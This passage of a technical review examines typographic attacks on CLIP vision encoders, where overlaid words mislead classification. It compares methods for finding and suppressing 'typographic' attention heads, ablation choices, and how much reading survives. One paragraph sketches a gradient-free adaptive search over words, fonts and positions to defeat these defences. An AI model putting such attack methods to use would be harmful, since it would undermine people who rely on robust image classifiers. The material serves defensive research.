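If the mean is 2.0, the standard deviation 0.5 and $\theta = 1$, the gate suppresses the head whenever the length exceeds 2.5. The gate needs almost no extra computation.

The idea relies on a typographic head being unusually active when an image contains text to copy. Hufe and colleagues had found a similar signal in head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B, whose total attention to patches separates ImageNet-100-typo from the original pictures with an AUROC of 0.887.

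With the Clarity Score selection, gating reduces the average loss of accuracy on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, while accuracy on RTA-100 drops from 69.9% to 67.7%. In ViT-bigG, the clean loss falls from 3.3 points to 0.4, and accuracy on the edited pictures rises from 75.2% to 76.9%. This fits the suspicion that some of the selected heads also help recognize objects, which the gate now lets them do. The nTAS selection loses less clean accuracy to begin with, so gating recovers only about 0.1 points on clean images. It also lowers RTA-100 accuracy by 1.4 points, so it seems worthwhile only if clean accuracy matters far more than robustness.

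The gate is also less selective than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that clean images rarely trigger it. For four of the ten combinations of model and score, the best threshold was only 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the lengths followed a normal distribution, about 40% of clean images would exceed that for any given head. They also chose $\theta$ by accuracy on half of the edited attack pictures, which requires labels, so the gated Clarity Score is no longer label-free. Length also doesn't indicate content, so the gate can't distinguish a misleading note from a shop sign that the model ought to read.

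An attacker could also adapt to any of these defences by trying a few hundred words, fonts and positions and keeping whichever works best. This search doesn't need gradients, although Hufe and colleagues consider it infeasible to test adaptive attacks because typographic attacks are not differentiable, which rules out using gradients to optimise the text against the modified model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that heavily warped or very faint lettering might get past their selected heads. Faint lettering could be a particular problem for the gated version, because it might mislead the model without making any one head active enough to trigger the gate.

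## How well do the scores predict which heads matter?

Suppressing a group of heads can restore CLIP's answers even if half the group does nothing. A stricter test is whether a score ranks individual heads by how much each matters. Liu and colleagues ran this test on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 in the appendices to their paper on label-free localization. The scores did clearly better than chance, but in the larger model they left most of the ordering unexplained.

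### Each head's own effect

The yardstick is the causal effect of a single head $h$:

$$c_h = \text{Acc}(\text{head } h \text{ suppressed}) - \text{Acc}(\text{unmodified model})$$

Liu and colleagues measured a head's effect as the change in object accuracy when that head is suppressed, using attacked pictures held out for this purpose. If suppressing one head raises accuracy from 55.0% to 56.2%, its effect is 1.2 percentage points. They measured this for every head in the last 20% of layers, which is 24 heads in ViT-B and 96 in ViT-H.

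They then compared the order of the heads by causal effect with their order by each score, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose four heads have effects of 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4 points, and a score swaps the first two but orders the others correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Because $\rho$ depends only on the order, it can be high even if the score doesn't predict the size of any effect.

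The table gives the correlations, with low clarity counted as more typographic. The last two columns show how many points of object accuracy the model gained on the held-out pictures when Liu and colleagues suppressed the whole group of heads that a score selected. They didn't run this second test for every score.

| Score | Correlation, ViT-B | Correlation, ViT-H | Group gain, ViT-B | Group gain, ViT-H |
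|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, one encoder per head | 0.712 | 0.404 | +19.1 | +14.9 |
| nTAS, one encoder per head | 0.569 | 0.350 | +12.5 | +15.3 |
| Clarity Score, undivided dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | – | – |
| nTAS, undivided dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | +14.4 | +17.6 |
| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | – | – |

In ViT-B, the six heads that the Clarity Score ranks as most typographic include five of the six with the largest causal effects. In ViT-H, the 24 top-ranked heads include about 11 of the 24 with the largest causal effects, compared with 6 expected by chance.

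Small differences between the correlations in the table mean little. If we treat the heads as a random sample, the 95% interval around ViT-B's 0.712 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, because the model has only 24 heads. The interval around ViT-H's 0.404 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee that a score selects a better group of heads. Of the three scores Liu and colleagues tested in ViT-H, the Clarity Score has the highest correlation but the smallest group gain. The correlation depends on the order of all 96 heads, while the gain depends only on the selected heads and how they work together.

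### What the dictionary adds

The gradient ratio in the last row ranks heads by how far their gradient attribution favours text, without using the dictionary. It does as well as the Clarity Score in ViT-H and better than nTAS in both models, so the dictionary isn't necessary for ranking heads, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The Clarity Score does better than the gradient ratio in ViT-B when it uses 50,000 images, but with 5,000 its correlation is 0.658, about the same as the gradient ratio's.

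The Clarity Score's advantage is that it works on ordinary photographs, with no added text. For this score, the design of the dictionary does matter. Liu and colleagues trained an undivided dictionary on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, with the same number of latents and the same data. They assigned each latent to the head that contributed most to it, but that head typically supplied only 10–14% of the latent's strength, when an even split would give 6–8%, so the assignment was close to arbitrary. The Clarity Score's correlation fell to 0.494 in ViT-B and to 0.116 in ViT-H, the latter hard to tell from zero.

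nTAS hardly changed, probably because it works with almost any set of directions, including random ones. The Clarity Score depends on which pictures activate a latent, and in an undivided dictionary those pictures reflect many heads at once.

In ViT-B, the dictionary with one encoder per head fails to reproduce 8.8–12.0% of the variance in the attention block's output, compared with 6.8–9.4% for the undivided dictionary. That loss of accuracy seems acceptable for scoring heads, but unnecessary if the gradient ratio is good enough for the purpose.

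### Random sets of heads

Suppressing heads might help under attack for reasons unrelated to reading, so a group's gain needs a baseline. For each of the five models, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets from the same late layers, each the size of the Clarity Score's selection, and suppressed them in the same way. The table gives changes in object accuracy, in points:

| Model | Attacked: Clarity Score selection | Attacked: random mean | Attacked: random range | Clean: Clarity Score selection | Clean: random mean |
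|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +18.6 | −5.1 | −35.9 to +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L | +14.6 | −0.8 | −45.3 to +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H | +23.3 | +7.9 | −14.1 to +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-G | +18.5 | +4.8 | −19.5 to +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG | +12.8 | −3.7 | −45.6 to +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

The selected heads beat the best random set in every model, though in ViT-bigG by only 0.2 points. The 95% interval for ViT-bigG's gain is 11.6 to 14.1, so that 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

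It's also unclear whether both sides of the comparison use the same pictures. The gains for the selection come from ImageNet-100-Text-D, the 5,000 pictures to which an image-editing model added words, while the random results are labelled "ImageNet-100-Text". The two are probably the same collection, because the paper abbreviates both names in the same way, but it doesn't state this. The choice of pictures matters, because on smaller subsets the selection gains 12.0 points in ViT-bigG and 14.9 in ViT-H, both below the best random result in the table.

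Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. A selection no better than random would beat all 20 draws about one time in 21, and the margins in the other four models range from 2 to 7 points.

A bigger reservation is that the random sets may be too easy to beat. They badly damaged ordinary recognition, and one set in ViT-B lowered accuracy on clean images by 62 points. A model that can no longer recognise objects will also do badly under attack, whether or not it still reads text. So some of the selection's advantage may come from avoiding heads that object recognition depends on.

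Liu and colleagues drew random heads uniformly from the late layers, so a random set could contain more heads from a critical layer than the selected set did. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, matched the layers too. They identified four heads in ViT-L that seemed to carry information about gender, then drew ten random sets with the same number of heads from each layer. Accuracy at naming people's occupations was 64.2% with the random sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, against 64.3% for the unmodified model. Because the random sets had so little effect, even a small effect of the chosen heads stood out. With the chosen heads, the measure of gender bias, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while the random sets left it at 0.381 on average.

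Matching by layer partly explains the narrow spread, but Yasser and colleagues also removed only four of 384 heads. They replaced each head's output with its average, which usually disrupts the model less than Liu and colleagues' method.

Hufe and colleagues compare Dyslexify only with Defense-Prefix and with blurring, and report no random-head control. The missing control matters most for ViT-H, where suppressing random heads raised accuracy under attack by 7.9 points on average. Some of that gain no doubt came from typographic heads in the random sets. Even so, an improvement in ViT-H is weaker evidence for a particular choice of heads than the same improvement in ViT-B.

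### Heads that CLIP does better without

Suppressing a head can also improve ordinary performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language ViT-B in turn and measured how well the model matched captions to photographs. The best single suppression raised average recall on the validation set from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing all the heads whose individual suppression had improved recall raised it to 82.5%. Suppressing the same heads raised recall by 1.5 points on separate test images.

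None of this involved misleading text. A head could therefore have a positive causal effect under attack simply because CLIP performs slightly better without it. This can't explain gains of 15 or 20 points, but it could easily change the ranking of heads whose individual effects are around one point. Subtracting a head's effect on clean images from its effect on attacked ones would remove most of the problem.

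### Scoring images that repeat a few words

The Clarity Score can miss text latents when the scoring images repeat the same words. To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues put different overlays on the same 2,500 images, recomputed the scores and compared them with the same causal effects. They also used DINOv2 instead of CLIP to measure how similar each latent's top images are.

| Overlay on the scoring images | CLIP, ViT-B | CLIP, ViT-H | DINOv2, ViT-B | DINOv2, ViT-H |
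|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One word on every image | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| A shape that isn't text | 0.610 | 0.251 | 0.555 | 0.177 |

Using five different words across the pictures does more harm than using one. A likely reason is that a single word makes all the pictures more alike, whichever latent they activate. With five, a latent that responds to one of the words is activated most by pictures containing that word, so it looks clear, while an object latent's top pictures contain a mixture of words. Even with 100 words, 69% of the text latents in ViT-B's last layer had the same word on at least half of their ten top images. Latents whose top images were concentrated on fewer words tended to have higher Clarity Scores, with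 correlations of 0.80 to 0.90.

The shape has almost no effect in ViT-B and only a small one in ViT-H, so the problem comes from the repeated words rather than the overlay itself. Measuring similarity with DINOv2 instead of CLIP largely fixes it. Both models compare the same top images, so those images still contained the information the score needs, and the problem was using CLIP to measure their similarity. On pictures without an overlay, though, CLIP's similarities give somewhat better rankings.

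Liu and colleagues note that the model's owner chooses the scoring images, so an attacker can't normally exploit this weakness. It could still arise by accident in a specialised collection. For instance, Hufe and colleagues note that X-rays often carry standard markers such as the letter "R". Scoring a medical model on such images would be close to the five-word case.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

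The Clarity Score's ranking depends on a trained dictionary, so it could change with the random seed used in training. Liu and colleagues retrained the ViT-B dictionaries with two more seeds. The correlation between any two of the three rankings was at least 0.989, and the selected heads didn't change.

More scoring images help one model much more than the other:

| Scoring images | Correlation with causal effects, ViT-B | Correlation with causal effects, ViT-H |
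|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.553 | 0.374 |
| 2,000 | 0.607 | 0.370 |
| 5,000 | 0.658 | 0.387 |
| 10,000 | 0.670 | 0.378 |
| 25,000 | 0.711 | 0.391 |
| 50,000 | 0.712 | 0.404 |

In ViT-H, different samples of 25,000 images give almost identical head rankings, but those rankings match the heads' measured causal effects only modestly. Using more images won't improve the match. Either the scores measure something other than causal effects, or the measurements of those effects are unreliable.

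The measured effect of suppressing a single head must contain some noise, because most heads change few answers. Suppose that suppressing a head corrects 30 answers out of 2,500 and spoils 20. Its effect is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.3, which is too imprecise to rank it among dozens of similar heads. This noise would lower every score's correlation with the measured effects, and it would be worse in a large model that divides the task among more heads. Measuring each head's effect separately on two halves of the images and correlating the results would show how high any score's correlation could get.

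Liu and colleagues also found that, within each of the 29 late layers of the five models, heads with lower Clarity Scores tend to have higher nTAS. In early layers the two scores are roughly unrelated. The agreement in late layers is reassuring because the scores have different weaknesses. For example, nTAS can be high for heads that react to the border where the text sits, but the Clarity Score uses photographs without such borders.

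This still doesn't show that CLIP's answers depend on the heads. Liu and colleagues call nTAS causal because it uses a gradient, but the gradient only describes how a feature would respond to a change in attention. Both scores might give a high rank to a head that responds strongly to text but whose output has no effect on later layers.

### Heads that cover for one another

Measuring each head's effect separately can miss heads that duplicate each other, as can Dyslexify's greedy search. Each head in such a pair shows zero effect when tested alone because the other does the same job, so a score that ranked the two first and second would look wrong even if the pair matters.

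Language models have many backups of this kind. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed heads from Pythia-1B one at a time and found that the rest of the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. The best-studied case concerns sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2-small completes with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

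Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set $S$ of important heads. Adapted to typographic attacks, the quantity to look at would be

$$c_{h \mid S} - c_h$$

where $c_{h\mid S}$ is the change in object accuracy from suppressing $h$ when the heads in $S$ are already off. A backup has a large positive value, while an irrelevant head stays near zero. In GPT-2-small, a version of this method that measures changes in the model's whole output separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The ordinary effect of removing one head gave only 0.603, little better than guessing.

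Removing groups of heads separately can also do more total damage than removing them together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which help language models continue a repeated passage. Removing the five heads per model whose attention best fitted that description destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition. These five belonged to a larger group. In four models, the damage from removing the five plus the damage from removing the rest of the group exceeded the damage from removing the whole group at once. Both parts were needed, so removing either one already did much of the harm.

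Suppressing many random combinations of heads gets around some of this. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did so for heads that bring image information into a model's written answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. They therefore switched off many sets of heads and fitted a linear regression,

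$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

where $x$ has a 1 for each head left on and a 0 for each head switched off, $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted strength of the correct answer, and $\theta$ gives each head's estimated contribution. On average the regression explained more than 77% of the variance in each of the ten models they tested. It also needed fewer heads to reproduce the model's answers than a ranking by single suppressions did.

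The regression would detect a pair of duplicate heads. If each head is on half the time, switching one off matters whenever the other is also off, so the regression assigns each head half the effect of switching off both, instead of none. The same procedure should be practical for the 24 late heads of ViT-B. Until someone runs it, the correlation of 0.40 in ViT-H could reflect a mediocre score, a measure of importance that doesn't account for backup heads, or both.

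### What takes the place of a suppressed head

A head's measured effect also depends on what replaces its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model would have used, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

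To reduce spoofing, they replace the component $A$ with the constant that changes the model's output least on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output for input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output when $A$ always has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No formula gives $a^*$, so the method starts from the component's average value and improves it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since included this technique.

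The choice of ablation method makes a large difference. For the median component on the "Mary and John" task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as substituting the average. The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful method designed for this task, which swaps in the component's output from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeros.

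These results come from a language model, but both kinds of error could also affect the CLIP experiments. Moving all of a head's attention to the class token may be a mild change for a typographic head, but it would make a head that normally attends to the object produce an unusual output. This may be one reason the random sets did so much damage.

Suppressing a head also doesn't fully delete its contribution, because the class token differs from image to image. By the last layers, the class token may already contain the written word, and the suppressed head can then copy it from there instead of from the letters. The test would underestimate how much such a head matters.

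Optimal ablation would need an adjustment here, because the model's normal answer under attack is often the written word, and a constant chosen to preserve that answer would work against the purpose of the test. Choosing the constant on clean pictures and then measuring object accuracy on attacked ones would avoid this problem.

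## What do typographic heads compute, and is reading all they do?

Calling a head "typographic" suggests that it specialises in reading, which could mean three things. The head might respond only to text, adding almost nothing to the class token when an image contains none. It might contribute only to reading, so that CLIP would lose no other ability without it. Or CLIP might be unable to read at all without such heads.

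A head can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a head responds only to lettering, but CLIP uses its output to tell books from boxes. Removing the head would then harm object recognition as well as reading. And if another head passes on the same words, CLIP could still read without the first one. There is fairly good evidence that a few CLIP heads respond mainly to text, but much less about what else they contribute to. Researchers have followed only one group of ablations with a reading test, and in that group reading did not depend only on these heads.

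### A head that reacts to watermarks

The best-documented case is head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which had the highest attention score. Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention this head gives to the patches as a whole. The values formed a single high peak on pictures with overlaid words, but two peaks on the original pictures. The researchers looked through the originals in the higher peak and found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags.

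So the head also reacts to text that was already in the images. Hufe and colleagues suggest that it attends mostly to the class token when an image has no text, and shifts to the patches when text appears.

The AUROC of 0.887 for telling attacked pictures from originals by this signal probably understates how well the head detects text. The comparison treats every original as free of text, but some originals contain writing. Suppose the head detected writing perfectly, and a share $q$ of the originals contained writing and looked just like attacked pictures to the head. The result would be

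$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.887 would then mean that about 23% of the originals contain text, which seems plausible for photographs from the web. Hufe and colleagues didn't report this share. Labelling the originals by whether they contain text and recalculating the AUROC would show whether text in the originals explains the score.

Even a perfect score would only measure where the head attends, and it wouldn't rule out that stripes, barcodes or other fine patterns attract the same attention. The evidence that the head responds to text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it responds only to text.

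### Words, nonsense and plain borders

Liu and colleagues tested more directly what their typographic heads respond to. They added a strip to one edge of each picture, kept its size and position fixed, and varied what it contained. For each kind of strip they ranked the late heads by nTAS and compared the ranking with the heads' causal effects:

| Content of the strip | Correlation with causal effects, ViT-B/16 | Correlation with causal effects, ViT-H/14 |
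|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.175 or less |
| Solid colour or blank | about 0.55 | 0.175 or less |

Scrambled letters worked at least as well as words and gave a similar ranking of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B and 0.794 in ViT-H. nTAS therefore finds heads that respond to script, whether or not it spells anything. This fits the earlier finding by Materzyńska and colleagues that CLIP can match pictures of nonsense strings.

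Without lettering, the ranking becomes much less useful in ViT-H but not in ViT-B. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the smaller model's typographic heads overlap with heads that attend to borders in general.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has three weaknesses. If these heads responded to any border, a textured strip should work as well as a blank one, but its correlation is clearly lower. Vision transformers also sometimes store information about the whole image in redundant patches, such as blank ones, so a head could attend to a blank strip for reasons unrelated to its edge. Finally, nTAS is a ratio, so a head that barely responds to the strip can still get a high score. Comparing the strength of each head's output for words and for blank strips would show whether the overlap is real.

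The strips didn't include other alphabets, musical notation or barcodes either, so it remains open how closely the heads are tuned to Latin letters.

### How a score for script can find heads that carry words

Typographic heads can be found equally well with nonsense text, but that doesn't rule out their carrying the identity of a word. Typographic attacks show that some part of CLIP does carry it. A signal that only indicated the presence of writing could confuse CLIP, but it couldn't make the model pick "goose" from a hundred labels. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the typographic heads, CLIP chose the written word less often. So these heads either pass on which word it is or help later heads to do so.

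nTAS can't distinguish a head that carries words from one that only signals lettering, because it measures where a feature's support comes from and not how strong the feature is. Take a latent that responds to the word "pot", in a head that puts 0.4 of its attention on the class token, 0.4 on a text patch and 0.2 on an object patch. Suppose that only the text patch carries the feature, with value $V$. The weighted average is $0.4V$, so the attributions are

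$$\text{text patch: } 0.4\,(V - 0.4V) = 0.24V, \qquad \text{object patch: } 0.2\,(0 - 0.4V) = -0.08V$$

The score sets the negative attribution to zero, so nTAS is $0.24V/0.24V = 1$ for any positive $V$. For example, $V$ might be 2 if the strip contains "pot" and 0.1 if it contains scrambled letters that share a few strokes with "pot". The latent would be twenty times as strong for the word, but both strips would give it the same nTAS.

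A head with many latents for particular words would therefore score about the same on words and on nonsense. Researchers have to look at the strength of its latents to find out what such a head passes on.

### Many latents prefer one word

In Liu and colleagues' test with 100 overlaid words, 69% of the text latents in ViT-B's last layer had the same word on at least five of their ten top images, as did 49% to 78% of those in each of the last six layers of ViT-H. If a latent responded equally to all 100 words, this would happen only two or three times in a million.

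Many of these latents therefore favour one word, although it isn't clear whether they respond to its meaning, spelling or shape. One example in the paper's overview diagram points to spelling, because the latent's top images show the names "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look similar but have no obvious connection in meaning. The number of such latents is also hard to interpret, because a large dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

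A failed experiment in the same paper supports the idea that text occupies many directions. Liu and colleagues tried to suppress individual text patches instead of whole heads, but this didn't restore accuracy under attack. To find the patches, they averaged each head's text latents into one "text direction" and measured how far each patch pointed along it. The average direction located text with an AUC of only 0.37 to 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), while single latents reached 0.74 to 0.92.

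Simple geometry explains why averaging might fail. Suppose a head has $m$ text latents whose directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Their average, scaled back to length 1, is

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

A patch that carries one word's feature with strength $s$ then has a value of only $s/\sqrt{m}$ along $\bar{u}$. With 100 word latents, the signal shrinks to a tenth, while unrelated content interferes as much as it would with a single latent. This dilution alone wouldn't push the AUC below 0.5, so in the worst heads the average direction must also include something more common in patches without text.

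This result seems to conflict with Basile and colleagues' finding that one direction in ViT-L's letter head produces almost the same letter phrases as the head's whole output. But the two results concern different models and different vectors. Basile and colleagues examined what the head adds to the class token, whereas the failed experiment examined what individual patches supply to the head. A head's main direction could roughly track the amount of lettering while many smaller directions still carry the identity of words.

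### Two heads and two pictures

Different heads may also handle different pieces of text. In Liu and colleagues' pictures of the boar with the sign "cauliflower" and the melon with the sticker "pot", the attribution map for head 7 in layer 10 covered only "cauliflower". The map for head 11 in layer 11 covered "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". Liu and colleagues think this suggests that reading is split among the heads.

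The second head is also a promising candidate because it appears to be the same head that Madasu and colleagues labelled "Letters". TextSpan and the learned dictionary work very differently, so their agreement on this head is stronger evidence than either label alone.

The two pictures don't show how the heads' roles differ, because the pictures differ in word, length, lettering style and background. One head might handle glowing signs and the other handwriting, or each might favour certain letters. Printing the same word in many styles, and many words in the same style, would distinguish these possibilities. If the heads specialise by word, a small list of attack words could easily miss some heads, and the fonts and words in the search images would partly determine which heads count as typographic.

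### Text features in the finished class token

Researchers have also looked for text features in the class token, which combines the contributions of all the heads. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 49,152 features on the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They compared each feature's average activity on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without a printed word, and kept the features that were much more active with the word. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected, to catch features the comparison had missed.

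This gave 495 features, or about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on the Disentangling photographs, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Text therefore affects many features of the finished class token, but only a small share of the dictionary. The count is generous because a cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so some of the added features may have little to do with text.

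Because the features come after every head, this method could catch text information from heads that nobody has labelled typographic. Its gain on RTA-100 was 6 points, half of Dyslexify's gain in ViT-B. The comparison is rough because the models have different patch sizes and starting accuracies, but it doesn't suggest that the features capture much more of the written word than the heads do.

Dreyer and colleagues found varied text features in the final class token of ViT-L. One latent responded to image captions, one to watermarks and one to the character "O" or "0", while others responded to car logos and electronics brands. The latent for "O" and "0" probably responds to shape, because it groups a letter with a digit that looks like it. The latents for captions and watermarks seem to track a kind of text, or where it usually appears, rather than any particular word. A logo is partly writing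 and partly picture, so it is hard to say whether a head that supplies the logo latent is reading or recognising an object.

They found these examples by searching for strongly active latents that matched none of the class names in ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with thousands more classes. The list therefore shows what kinds of text features exist but not how common each kind is.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much each latent contributes to a particular answer. If $a_j$ is the activity of latent $j$ and $y$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and a caption, they estimate the contribution as

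$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They applied this to ViT-B/16 on a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures, looking for pictures that matched the wrong class unusually well and for latents that contributed far more than usual to the match. After checking the results by hand, they had 232 recurring failures. Ambiguous words such as "crane" accounted for 76, compound nouns for 78, misleading visual associations for 57 and text in the picture for 21. Text in ordinary photographs can therefore mislead CLIP too, which matters for any experiment that treats ImageNet as text-free.

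Captions of the form "an image of ..." made these text failures less common than the bare class name did. The picture was the same in both cases, so the output of every head was too. How much a text feature contributes to an answer therefore depends on both the captions and the picture, and a head that looks harmless with one set of captions could matter with another.

### How much reading survives

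If reading depended only on the selected heads, CLIP should fail at it once they are turned off. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of single words. CLIP had to pick the word in each photograph from the standard small list of 50 candidates or the medium list of 1,000, so guessing would succeed 2% or 0.1% of the time.

| Model | Small list, before | Small list, after | Medium list, before | Medium list, after |
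|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 31 points on the small list and by 9 to 20 on the medium one. In ViT-B, switching off 8 of 144 heads cut the model's reading accuracy by more than half, while its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures rose slightly. This is the strongest evidence that these heads matter far more for reading than for naming objects.

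But every model could still read far better than chance. ViT-H kept about four fifths of its accuracy on the small list, although the same ablation had recovered 72% of the accuracy it lost to printed attacks. These results are compatible because the word in a typographic attack competes with an object, so weakening the word's influence a little can be enough for the model to name the object instead. A cropped word has no competing object, so the model can pick "goose" from a list even if only a faint trace of it remains, as long as the traces of the other words are fainter.

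The IIIT5K pictures may also cause other heads to respond to text. A word fills most of each picture, so a head that normally attends to objects has little else to attend to. It could pass on information about the letters that it wouldn't pass on if they were on a small note stuck to a cup.

The losses were proportionally larger on the medium list in every model. In ViT-L, the ablation removed 46% of the accuracy on the small list and 57% on the medium list. Perhaps the remaining heads still carry rough information, such as a word's length and a few of its letters, which identifies a word among 50 more reliably than among 1,000. This is only a guess, because a harder test would also magnify any general loss of detail. Analyzing the errors would help, since a model with only rough information should confuse words that look alike.

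Hufe and colleagues didn't design their search to find every head involved in reading, and it can miss heads that duplicate each other. The result therefore shows that CLIP doesn't read only through the selected heads, but it could still read only through typographic heads if we count those the search missed. This test, too, has no random-head control, so some of the loss might come from switching off any heads in the same layers.

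Liu and colleagues didn't test how well the model reads after they suppress the heads they selected, and they leave this to future work. Suppressing these heads protects ViT-H better than suppressing Dyslexify's, but nobody knows whether it also impairs reading more.

### Reading begins before the late heads

A late head can copy a word only if earlier layers have preserved the shapes of its letters or turned them into something more useful. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the connections between components as well as the components themselves. They treated each attention head and MLP block of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 as a node in a graph, where a connection carries one component's output into the input of a later one.

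To find the connections involved in an attack, they ran the model on a picture containing a word and on the same picture without it. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the value from the first run with the value from the second. If the answer hardly changed, they left the replacement in place. The remaining connections formed the circuit for that attack.

They next estimated how the text changed the output of each component in the circuit at each position in the picture, and subtracted that change while the model was running. With a large overlaid word, accuracy under attack rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. The attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, but the researchers report results at the subtraction strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so this drop is less impressive than it sounds. With words along the border,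 the same level of protection lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 7.2 points.

Żukowska and colleagues' intervention also worked when they limited it to connections into the early layers, and random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. So information about the word passes through identifiable components early in the network. This is compatible with the late rise in Hufe and colleagues' word probes, because they probed only the class token. Early components can process the letters at the patch tokens, and later heads can carry the result to the class token. Żukowska and colleagues' intervention may work in early layers because it changes the patch tokens, which Dyslexify leaves alone.

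This method needs more information about the attack than the head-based ones do. Żukowska and colleagues built circuits for 13 words that were effective in attacks, and they appear to have estimated the changes separately for each word and layout. The choice of word mattered a great deal in their tests, where a large "orange" turned the answer to "orange" on 56.5% of pictures, while "projectile" never succeeded. Subtracting a change tailored to one word also avoids the averaging that made Liu and colleagues' single text direction fail, though the two methods differ in too many ways to compare directly.

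Circuits found for the same object class from different samples of pictures shared only part of their connections. The overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. If the same is true of reading, there may be no single correct list of typographic heads.

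### What else the heads might do

Most late heads are not clearly "reading" or "seeing" heads. Liu and colleagues classify only the heads with the most extreme scores. They say in their introduction that the latents in individual heads are overwhelmingly of one type or the other, but the unclassified heads in the middle make this hard to accept as a general rule.

Heads with the same middling score can also work very differently. A head's nTAS is the average over its latents, so a score of 0.5 could mean that half of them respond to text and half to objects, or that every latent draws on both text and object patches. Suppressing the first kind of head would remove some object recognition along with some reading, though one could in principle switch off only its text latents. The second kind would have no separate text latents to switch off. Plotting the scores of individual latents in each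 head would show which kind is more common.

The main evidence that high-scoring heads contribute only to reading is that suppressing them usually causes little loss of clean accuracy. But the clean tests measure how well CLIP names objects, dishes and aircraft. If a head also helped with counting, recognising a place or judging a style, suppressing it could leave accuracy on all of these tests intact. The "Counting" head in ViT-L, whose phrases cover both digits and groups of people, shows that such a mixture is possible.

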